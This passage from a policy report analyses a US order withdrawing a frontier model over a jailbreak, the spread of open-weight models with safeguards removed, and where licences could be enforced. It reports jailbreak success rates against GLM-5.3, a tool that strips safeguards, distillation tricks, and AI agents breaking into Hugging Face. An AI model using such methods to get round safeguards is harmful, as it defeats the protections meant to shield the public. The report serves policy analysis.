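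The other terms were much less favourable. The share of misuse that involved Fable and Mythos (c) was probably small, because Fable had been available for only three days and all of Anthropic's other models stayed online, as did those of its competitors. That share would have grown if Fable had remained available.

Substitution (s) is the only term with published test results. Anthropic tried Amazon's technique on weaker models and found that many of them could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot, could write the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities. On these results, s was close to 1 for that technique, so blocking it would have prevented almost no misuse.

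Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but the government could easily have checked it, because Anthropic named the models it tested and most were its own or OpenAI's. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for them. According to Anthropic, researchers at the centre tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

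The new classifier probably prevents little misuse of this kind either. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was one of the models Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities.

A better argument for the order concerns jailbreaks that nobody had found yet. If someone had discovered a universal jailbreak in June, the public could have used Fable for much of what Mythos can do, and no other model was an equal substitute. Anthropic expects people to find such jailbreaks eventually. The order removed this risk for 19 days. Nobody knows how likely a discovery was in that time, and the risk returned when Fable did, though what Anthropic learned from the review may have reduced it.

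The order may also have helped attackers. The organisations with Mythos were using it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. For two weeks they could not use it, so any flaw they would have fixed in that time stayed open longer. Other lawful users in the US and abroad also lost access, and some European lawmakers described the US government's power to cut off access as a "kill switch".

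The letter was also poorly aimed at misuse, because it restricted people by nationality rather than by what they might do. It required a licence for a Canadian hospital repairing its software but not for an American criminal. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company that already verified its users' identities could have obeyed the letter and kept serving all Americans, including fraudsters.

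No published evidence shows how much misuse the order prevented. Anthropic may be able to provide some, since it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. It could report how many accounts it caught attempting serious misuse before the shutdown, and whether those accounts then tried its older models. If most did, the order mainly shifted misuse to those models. Anthropic would not see misuse by people who switched to another company, so even a large fall in the misuse it detected would not prove that misuse fell overall.

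Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks that would help with future cases. It rates how much a jailbreak lets the user do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find. Based on Anthropic's results, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion, which measures substitution, and a regulator using the scale would have had little reason to withdraw a model.

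### A security measure or an unchecked power

The administration's defenders can point out that the warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had no obvious wish to see Fable withdrawn. Officials knew that the underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking, and they could not be sure on 12 June that the flaw was minor. A short pause can be reasonable in those circumstances even if it later proves unnecessary. The department lifted the controls in less than three weeks. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

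Critics suspect a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, during a dispute over how the military could use its models. In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation had violated the company's constitutional rights, and wrote of an "empty invocation of national security" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). But in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). Neither case was about the June letters.

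The government also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which is some evidence that officials were not simply punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request and kept about 20 customers, while Anthropic received an order and lost all of them for two weeks. Officials could say that OpenAI had cooperated sooner and that nobody had reported a comparable flaw in its model. It is unclear from the public record whether politics played a part.

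The objection to unchecked power applies whatever the motive. Lutnick could impose the licence by private letter, without publishing evidence or consulting another department, and could lift it on terms that only his department interprets. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that the same power would let a president give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay a company while a favoured competitor went ahead. The two Ninth Circuit judges who sided with Bernstein in 1999 objected to the encryption rules on similar grounds.

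This discretion could also make the control less useful against misuse. Amazon reported a flaw in a partner's model, and the government responded by shutting the model down. Researchers who find a flaw may now hesitate to tell officials if they or their employer depend on the model, and developers may be slower to discuss flaws they find themselves. A published standard for what triggers a withdrawal would reduce that reluctance, and a later section covers bills that would create one.

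## How open-weight models spread and what they are misused for

The US government could shut down Fable 5 in an evening because every copy was on computers that Anthropic controlled. About six weeks later Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3, which rivalled Fable in programming tests. One American start-up founder urged people to download this "local Fable 5" so that nobody could take it away, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3 Just Went Open Source* (2026). How much such a release adds to misuse depends on how capable the model is and who uses it.

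### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 on 17 July 2026 and uploaded the weights to the model-sharing site Hugging Face ten days later. Seven hours before the upload, the model's page on the site, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), showed 1,821 people waiting for it. Li's *Moonshot AI Open-Sources Kimi K3* (2026), a report for a Chinese business newspaper, put the number at nearly 3,700 half an hour before the upload. More than 4,000 users "liked" the model in its first 30 minutes, which Hugging Face's chief executive called the fastest start in the site's history.

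These figures measure interest rather than use. Even download counts would be only a rough guide to use, because an automated system may download the same file many times, and a single copy on a company's server may serve thousands of people.

Several companies had K3 running on their own systems the same day. They included Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks, which run models for paying customers, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. After that, deleting K3's Hugging Face page would not have withdrawn the model.

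The model's size does limit who can run it. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about three times as many as Moonshot's K2.5. At 16 bits (two bytes) for each weight, a common full precision, they take up:

2.8 × 10^12 × 2 bytes = 5.6 terabytes

Compression stores each weight less precisely. At four bits per weight, a format that Huawei's chips supported from the first day, the weights shrink to about 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill about 40 of these chips at full precision or ten when compressed. Processing requests takes additional memory. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes could hold about 2% of the compressed weights.

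Hardly any criminals will run K3 at home, then. They could rent the chips or pay a company that already hosts the model. Either way, another business stands between them and the weights. (The next section considers whether a licence could work through such businesses.)

People can run smaller models without such help. An August 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models available. If that still holds, someone with a good home computer can now run a model about as capable as the best hosted ones of late 2025.

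Moonshot published the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

### Altered and compressed copies

Some people who download open weights remove the safeguards and publish the altered models. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 of these models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each altered model. Compression makes the models easier to run on ordinary computers.

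Altering models and compressing them is mostly the work of different people. At least 1,055 accounts published altered models, and 61% of them published only one. Compression is much more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52% of the compressed copies. One of those three, which had published 936 compressed models, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs reports that copies of that account's models still exist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many.

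Altering a model used to take some expertise. After a free tool automated the work in November 2025, the number of newly altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. A 2025 study by Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs, found that altered models complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

In an earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead traced how models on Hugging Face derive from one another and from harmful training data, and identified 11,598 that lacked safeguards. They tested a random sample of 84 and found none misidentified, which suggests that at most about 4% of the total were. A third of the models had also spread to other platforms.

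People had downloaded 25 of these models more than a million times each. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million downloads. Its developer released it for others to build on, without safeguards, so there were none to remove. Most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with misuse.

Adding the compressed and merged models to 10a Labs' count gives about 12,200, close to Lin's total. This is a coincidence, and we can't use the two totals to judge whether the number is growing, because Lin and colleagues included models that never had safeguards, while 10a Labs looked for models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. 10a Labs also used an AI model to classify what it found, didn't check the results by hand, and didn't search Chinese platforms or private collections.

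Both counts also provide little information about the most capable models. Of the altered models and copies that 10a Labs found, 41% had between three and eight billion weights, less than a three-hundredth the size of K3. Thousands of altered small models may add less danger than one altered frontier model if the small ones can do little that a search engine can't.

People who build software with these models seem to choose whatever is easiest to install. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an altered model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool and around the time Ollama, which installs a model with one command, became well established. Criminals who bought gun kits instead of printing free designs showed a similar preference.

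### How many months behind

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and hosted models by counting the months from a hosted model's release to the release of the first open-weight model that matches it. For example, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, was about as good at short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, so the gap was four months.

That comparison comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested models in simulated computer networks. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that simulation, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

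Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI combines many public tests into one index of overall capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, runs its own evaluations. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking. The most recent figures, from 3 December, are those of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

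| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 under a stricter rule) |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Raschka | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Raschka | Overall | Amazon Ergo | 6 |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

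Part of the difference comes from what counts as a match. Epoch AI says an open-weight model has caught up if it is not clearly worse than the hosted one. When Epoch required a higher score instead, its estimate rose from four months to six.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Suppose a hosted model comes out in January, a much better one follows in April, and an open-weight model matches the January one in June. AISI would count from January and report five months. Epoch counts from the last day when no hosted model was better than the open-weight one, which here is in April, and gets two months. Epoch's figure then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and Epoch publishes the average over the whole period.

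The gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3 topped a public ranking for coding web pages, ahead of the best hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Li. But The Decoder reported that CAISI found it was far behind leading US models at exploiting software flaws.

Most of these figures probably understate the gap. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Developers of hosted models also hold back some of their best models, which an index can't include because outsiders can't test them. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, which creates a smaller error in the other direction.

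The evidence is mixed on whether the gap is closing. In AISI's tests, it shrank from 6–10 months for models released in 2025 to 4–7 months. But Epoch's overall average rose from three months to four, and Lee and Barry's later estimate for hacking is at the top of AISI's range. Only a few open-weight models compete for the lead, so one strong release can shift any of these numbers.

There is much less evidence for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models it tested, but that measures the model's safeguards rather than its knowledge. General ability gives a rough idea of how long open-weight models take to catch up. According to CFG's *Beyond the binary*, Anthropic warned in 2025 that its Opus 4 might increase the risk from chemical, biological and similar weapons. Two months after Opus 4's release, an open-weight model from Alibaba scored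 slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. That index does not measure how well a model can guide laboratory work, so the delay for biological weapons could have been much longer.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates the gap between release dates from the time a given group needs to switch to a substitute and the time defenders need to put protections in place. If two releases are four months apart, a gang that has to find hardware and adapt the new model could take longer than four months, while a gang that can trick the hosted model into helping doesn't have to wait at all.

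### Which models misusers choose

The best-documented misuse involves hosted models. In late 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign in which AI did almost all of the hacking. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind. The hackers used Claude, so Anthropic had records of what they asked it to do.

Altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tool for making sexual images of children with AI, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. A licence that covered only hosted models would not affect most of this abuse.

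Criminals also use open-weight text models, though nobody knows how often. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings related to models without safeguards, mainly for erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers how to build cheap replacements for the chatbots that other criminals sell. The researchers also found that 52 of 188 AI applications on the open web ran on models without safeguards. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

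10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 GitHub programs it examined, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their authors designed them for purposes such as fraud or malware. The others could be used lawfully or harmfully. These figures count published programs rather than attacks, and many of the programs may have hardly any users. On average, the 1,643 programs had about seven stars, which GitHub users give to programs they like.

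The newest open-weight models are capable of serious attacks. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

The safeguards on these models do little to prevent such use, even before anyone alters them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.AI, but government testers found similar weaknesses in the previous version. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help develop exploits, and AISI reported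 that safeguards barely hindered its tests.

Open weights can also make hosted models less secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar hosted models, where the developer's monitoring makes them harder to discover.

This evidence doesn't show which kind of model misusers prefer, because misuse of hosted models is far more likely to be discovered. A developer can search the requests to its hosted model and publish what it finds, but when someone runs a model on their own machine, nobody else sees the requests. Investigators may learn of the misuse only if they seize the computer or the user talks about it online. A scam email also looks much the same to its victim whichever model wrote it.

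Even a large difference in reported misuse between hosted and open-weight models could therefore be misleading. If people misused hosted and open-weight models 1,000 times each, and developers discovered 10% of the hosted cases while investigators discovered 1% of the open-weight ones, published reports would show 100 hosted cases and ten open-weight ones. For an open-weight model running on a commercial host, the chance of discovery is somewhere in between, since the host could keep records but may not look at them.

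Some evidence instead overstates open-weight misuse. Counts of altered models include those whose safeguards people removed to write adult fiction or to stop the model refusing harmless questions. Widely reported security problems are also a poor guide to misuse. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered the danger after a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October 2026. But criminals have not necessarily used a newly disclosed flaw, and the number of disclosures does not show which models found the flaws.

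Most plausibly, misusers choose between hosted and open-weight models according to the task. Hosted models are more capable and don't require users to have their own hardware, so they suit difficult hacking operations that can continue after losing a few accounts. Open-weight models suit people who can manage with a slightly less advanced model and whose requests a hosted model would refuse or its provider would report. If so, the share of misuse that a rule on hosted models covers (c in the formula from the first section) would be fairly high for advanced hacking and low for abusive images. No data exist to estimate either share.

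### What open weights are good for

The features that help misusers also help legitimate users. AISI points out that organisations can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on a version that the provider can't change or withdraw. Businesses that lost access to Fable in June would have valued that stability. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

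Open-weight models are also often cheaper to use, including for attackers. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this overstates the benefit because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

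Test results support part of Delangue's case. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared models on steps in detecting cyberattacks, such as writing rules that spot an intruder. On every measure, the best open-weight model scored within 0.04 of the best hosted one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical open-weight model was further behind, for example scoring 0.57 against 0.71 at writing database searches for signs of an attack. A security team would therefore have to choose its model carefully.

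Scientists and doctors may also benefit from open-weight models. *Archi* (2026) describes an AI assistant for staff at CMS, a particle physics experiment at CERN. The best open-weight model did worse than GPT-5.5 but matched GPT-5.3, which was about four months old, and the researchers thought lower cost and better privacy also mattered in choosing a model. In a test of cancer treatment decisions, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 14.5% higher than the open-weight GLM-5.1 but cost 5.5 times as much. Hospitals can also inspect an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so patient records don't have to leave the hospital.

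The total value of these benefits is unknown. CFG found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, and the large figures it cites are for open-source software and open science in general. Some restrictions would preserve some of the benefits. The CMS researchers were considering a model about four months behind the frontier, so a rule that delayed the release of weights by a few months would hinder them much less than a ban. The delay could hinder security teams more than the researchers, because attackers may already have the newest hosted models.

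## Enforcing a licence on open-weight models through publishers, hosts, clouds and chips

After Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, no single company could withdraw the model. A government that wants to license open-weight models must therefore decide where to apply the licence. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, the stages of supply with few enough companies to police. The four candidates are publishers, hosts, clouds and chips.

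| Point of control | Who would have the duty | What they can see | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Developers | The model, its training and its test results | Publishing from another country, leaks |
| Distribution | Sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai | Files, uploaders and downloads | Other sites, direct file sharing |
| Running the model | Cloud companies | Customers, payments and sometimes requests | Foreign clouds, private hardware |
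| Training new models | Chip sellers and data centres | Buyers and large users of computing power | Smuggling, other chips, more efficient training |

### Developers before publication

Refusing a licence before publication is the only option that leaves no copies of the model to track down. In January 2025 the United States created an export licence for model weights but exempted every open-weight model.

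The rule covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. It could also apply to weights that a foreign company trained abroad, if the data centre used chips under US export control, as National Law Review explains. But Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that weights freely available to the public needed no licence.

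ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a second exemption, for closed models trained with less compute than the most advanced published model, so the threshold could rise over time. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. Officials reasoned that nobody would steal or smuggle a weaker model when a stronger one was free. They also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks at the time.

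This was an unusually direct attempt to account for substitution (s in the formula) in a rule. But it measured substitutes by training compute, so an efficient open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 would not have changed the threshold. A developer could also avoid the rule by publishing its model's weights, as under the White House framework of August 2026.

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, gave companies 120 days to comply. In May 2025, days before that period ended, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out how well the licence would work. It formally removed the control on weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

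Even if a new American licence covered open-weight models, it would miss the best ones. If the US government had stopped Amazon from publishing its Ergo model, anyone who wanted an open-weight model could still have downloaded China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months closer to the frontier than Ergo. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* warns that restricting American releases would push users towards Chinese models, which it says accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. The article focuses on American influence, but people who misuse models can switch just as easily.

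A developer could also give the weights only to approved people. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* suggests this for models that could, for example, help to design biological weapons, with vetted researchers getting full access. Meta tried something similar in February 2023, when it sent the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied. About a week later someone leaked them as a torrent, which lets people share a file directly without a central site. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model kept circulating. A legal penalty might have made the leaker more careful. But each additional researcher a scheme approves is another person who could leak the weights, and one leak is enough for them to spread beyond the approved group.

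### Sites that host weights

A hosting site can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so compressing or retraining the model would defeat this check. The site could instead compare the structure and weights of each upload with those of the banned model, which is harder but would catch many altered copies.

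Hosts have removed models before, usually without a government order. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a message board known for offensive content. A copy remained available on the Internet Archive. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, but other users uploaded the model there again.

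The largest removal was at Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models made to imitate real people, which users had often used to make sexual images without consent. The news site 404 Media reported that by July users had uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

The files survived each time, but the removals made them harder to find. Someone looking for a removed model has to learn that it exists and where it went, and some people will give up. Nobody seems to have measured how much use fell afterwards. Civitai's models moved to another site partly because the two sites had different rules. A law that bound both would have blocked the easiest move, but not sharing through torrents or sites abroad.

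Civitai's ban also suggests that a government need not rely on the host alone, because payment companies got Civitai to change its rules without any new law. This pressure works on a site with paying customers but is much less effective against volunteers sharing torrents.

### Cloud companies that run the models

The largest open-weight models need more hardware than most people own, which gives cloud companies some control over who can use them. The cost of renting that hardware is a much smaller obstacle. A Nvidia B300, a data-centre chip with 288 gigabytes of memory, cost $7.19 an hour to rent in November, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A server with eight of them has about 2.3 terabytes, enough for the 1.4 terabytes of compressed Kimi K3:

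8 × $7.19 ≈ $58 an hour, or about $1,400 a day

A teenager would probably not pay that, but a ransomware gang easily could.

What a cloud company can detect depends on what it sells. Some companies run the model themselves and charge for its answers. They can read requests, block dangerous ones and keep records, much as the developer of a hosted model can. Others rent out only the chips. They know who the customer is and how heavily the chips are being used, but normally not which model is running or what it is doing.

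A licence could therefore require companies of the first kind to add the safeguards that an open-weight developer can't enforce. This would restore some of the monitoring lost at publication without needing to ban any model. People on both sides of the open-weights debate could accept much of this. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, opposes bans on open-weight models but thinks that firms selling access may be able to prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else, because they see accounts, payments and patterns of use.

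US officials have not banned cloud companies from running any particular open-weight model, so there is little experience to judge by. The 2025 framework only warned cloud companies to look out for suspicious customers who wanted to train an advanced model and take the weights away. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires buyers, as a condition of sale, to screen remote users and keep out those who are not authorised.

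Customer checks can fail on a large scale even at a company that is looking for abuse. According to Stout, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to resemble an ordinary busy customer's, and a fraud gang might need only a handful of accounts.

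Customers who expect to be refused can also go to a cloud company in another country. Alibaba and Huawei were running K3 on the day Moonshot published it, and an American rule could not easily stop either from serving foreign customers. People who run small models at home don't need a cloud company.

### Suppliers of training chips

Controls on chips can only slow the arrival of new models, and they don't affect models that people have already downloaded. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the United States has required a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, including their subsidiaries in other countries. Chinese developers could still rent computing power from data centres owned by other companies.

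The rule of 19 November 2026 on data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies was meant to close this gap. It applies when the exporter knows that its chips will go to such a data centre, and to chips already delivered if the data centre later starts serving these companies. Overseas data centres with these customers must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

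Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power. Nvidia's H200 chip scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40% of their top speed, which is typical in training, 760 of these chips would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's upper threshold. They could train DeepSeek-R1's base model in about four months. The rule therefore makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips, but a smaller, efficient one is still feasible. The rule does not prevent misuse of existing models, because running a compressed K3 takes only about ten H200s, and it does not cover most criminals, because they are not Chinese companies.

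A developer might try to spread its work over several data centres, each below the limit, so the rule adds together sites that are networked to work as one. Smuggling may be harder to stop. US investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the White House says Moonshot used restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. Developers could also get round the rule by using Chinese-made chips. Stout thinks these may be a generation behind but are catching up, and that enough electricity can make up for much of the difference.

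The first reports suggest the rule could delay Chinese models. According to The Business Times, people familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, by the end of the year, but the rule could push that into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

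These forecasts came from unnamed people a week after the rule began, so they can't show its effects. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. The sources may also be exaggerating, since blaming Washington would help excuse a late product.

Z.AI was behind schedule before the rule existed. It had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and one source blamed the delay partly on American developers' defences against distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes some of these defences. In October, for example, Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning. Private companies may therefore have slowed the spread of open-weight models without any licensing requirement. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront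 Dire Future* treats the rule and these defences together, and their overlap will make the rule's own effect difficult to measure.

Even a long delay between releases would reduce misuse less than its length suggests. Suppose each new model from one developer is three months behind the frontier when it is released. With six months between releases, the developer's latest model is six months behind on average, and nine months behind just before the next release. With a year between releases, the average is nine months. Doubling the interval adds three months to the average lag, and less if another developer publishes a good model in the meantime.

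Z.AI has partly worked around the chip shortage. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Limits on chips gave Chinese developers a reason to become more efficient, and the techniques they invent will keep working even if the limits end.

### The dispute over Chinese models

The best open-weight models come mainly from China, so American officials have looked for ways to keep them out of the United States. Early in 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of all Chinese models and exports of American ones to China. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List of organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. By July 2026 officials had also discussed cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases, according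 to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

The dispute escalated between K3's launch and the publication of its weights. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent then said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft. Moonshot published the weights five days later anyway.

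Neither threat would have done much to stop downloads. Stout points out that the Entity List restricts what Americans can supply to a company but doesn't prevent them from downloading what it publishes. A ban under the president's emergency economic powers would be limited by an exemption for "informational materials", which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects restrictions on services and transactions to fare better in court. If so, the government has a stronger legal basis for acting against a cloud company that sells access to K3 than against a student who downloads it.

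On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open weights. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. James (2026) notes in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that the letter doesn't mention China, although it appeared four days after reports of a renewed push to ban Chinese models.

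By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined within days but Anthropic did not. The signatories include Hugging Face, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, so hosts, clouds and chip suppliers that would have to enforce a restriction are campaigning against one. They would probably obey a clear law, since they have large businesses to protect, but they are less likely to look hard for violations that the law doesn't oblige them to find.

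The government has not yet restricted Chinese models or punished their developers. In November officials were discussing a milder measure that would require American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It would affect firms such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses an Alibaba model. This would be a form of registration for users, and might embarrass some businesses into switching. It would not reduce misuse, because criminals would not comply.

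Misuse has played a small part in this dispute. Officials have talked mainly about stolen technology and American dependence on China, and a measure that solved both problems could still leave criminals with every model they have now. Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, and a government could most easily require safeguards from providers like these.

### Whether an imperfect ban would still reduce misuse

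*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes the most direct case for enforcement. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants developers of open-weight models to go through the same safety review as other developers, and wants the government to ban models that fail. People could still find a banned model, but governments also ban guns and sexual images of children without expecting perfect obedience. Most users get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on a cloud service such as Amazon's, and US law applies to both. A ban would push the model onto the dark web, where ordinary people seldom go.

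Tony Peng, an AI journalist whom MacCarthy quotes, replies that weights spread around the world in minutes. On this view, a US ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers, and criminals abroad would still download the model.

The gun comparison supports MacCarthy's argument less than it first appears to. Permit laws probably do reduce gun homicide despite evasion, but guns can't be copied for everyone who wants one the way model weights can.

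Illegal images are a better comparison because they are also files that anyone can copy. But these images have no lawful use, so a platform can delete them on sight and the police can prosecute anyone who keeps them. K3 has thousands of lawful users, many of whom downloaded it before any ban could have started. Removing most copies of an abusive image also prevents much of the harm, because each additional person who sees it adds to the harm. The same is true of models that people use for fake nudes or petty fraud, but not of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one copy with the wrong group could do nearly all the damage.

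Both sides are therefore right about different people. Casual misusers would be the easiest to stop, because they tend to use whatever is simplest to install, just as most people in the 1990s used the weak encryption that came with their browser. Many don't handle weights and instead pay for a website or app that runs an altered model. Removing the model from the main hosts and clouds would take those options away from many of them. The ban would work less well for image generators and small text models, which people can run at home and have already copied widely.

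Enforcement would hinder criminal groups with money and some technical skill much less. They could get the model from a torrent or a foreign site and rent a server abroad. This would take time and might bring them into contact with a company that keeps records, so a few would get caught. But criminals already sell chatbots to one another, and a group that had a banned model running could sell access to others, including casual misusers who would never have set it up themselves.

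The ban could also hurt such groups' targets, because American hospitals and security firms would obey it and lose a tool that their attackers kept. A licence could exempt approved defenders, but smaller organisations, which often have the weakest security, would probably find it hard to get approval.

A ban enforced through hosts and clouds would hardly affect hostile governments, which can store the weights and run them on their own computers. Some can also train models themselves. Just Security's article on export controls similarly suggests that China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups depend more on open ones. Of the four controls, only limits on chips have much chance of slowing a state, and mainly one that can't make or smuggle in enough chips.

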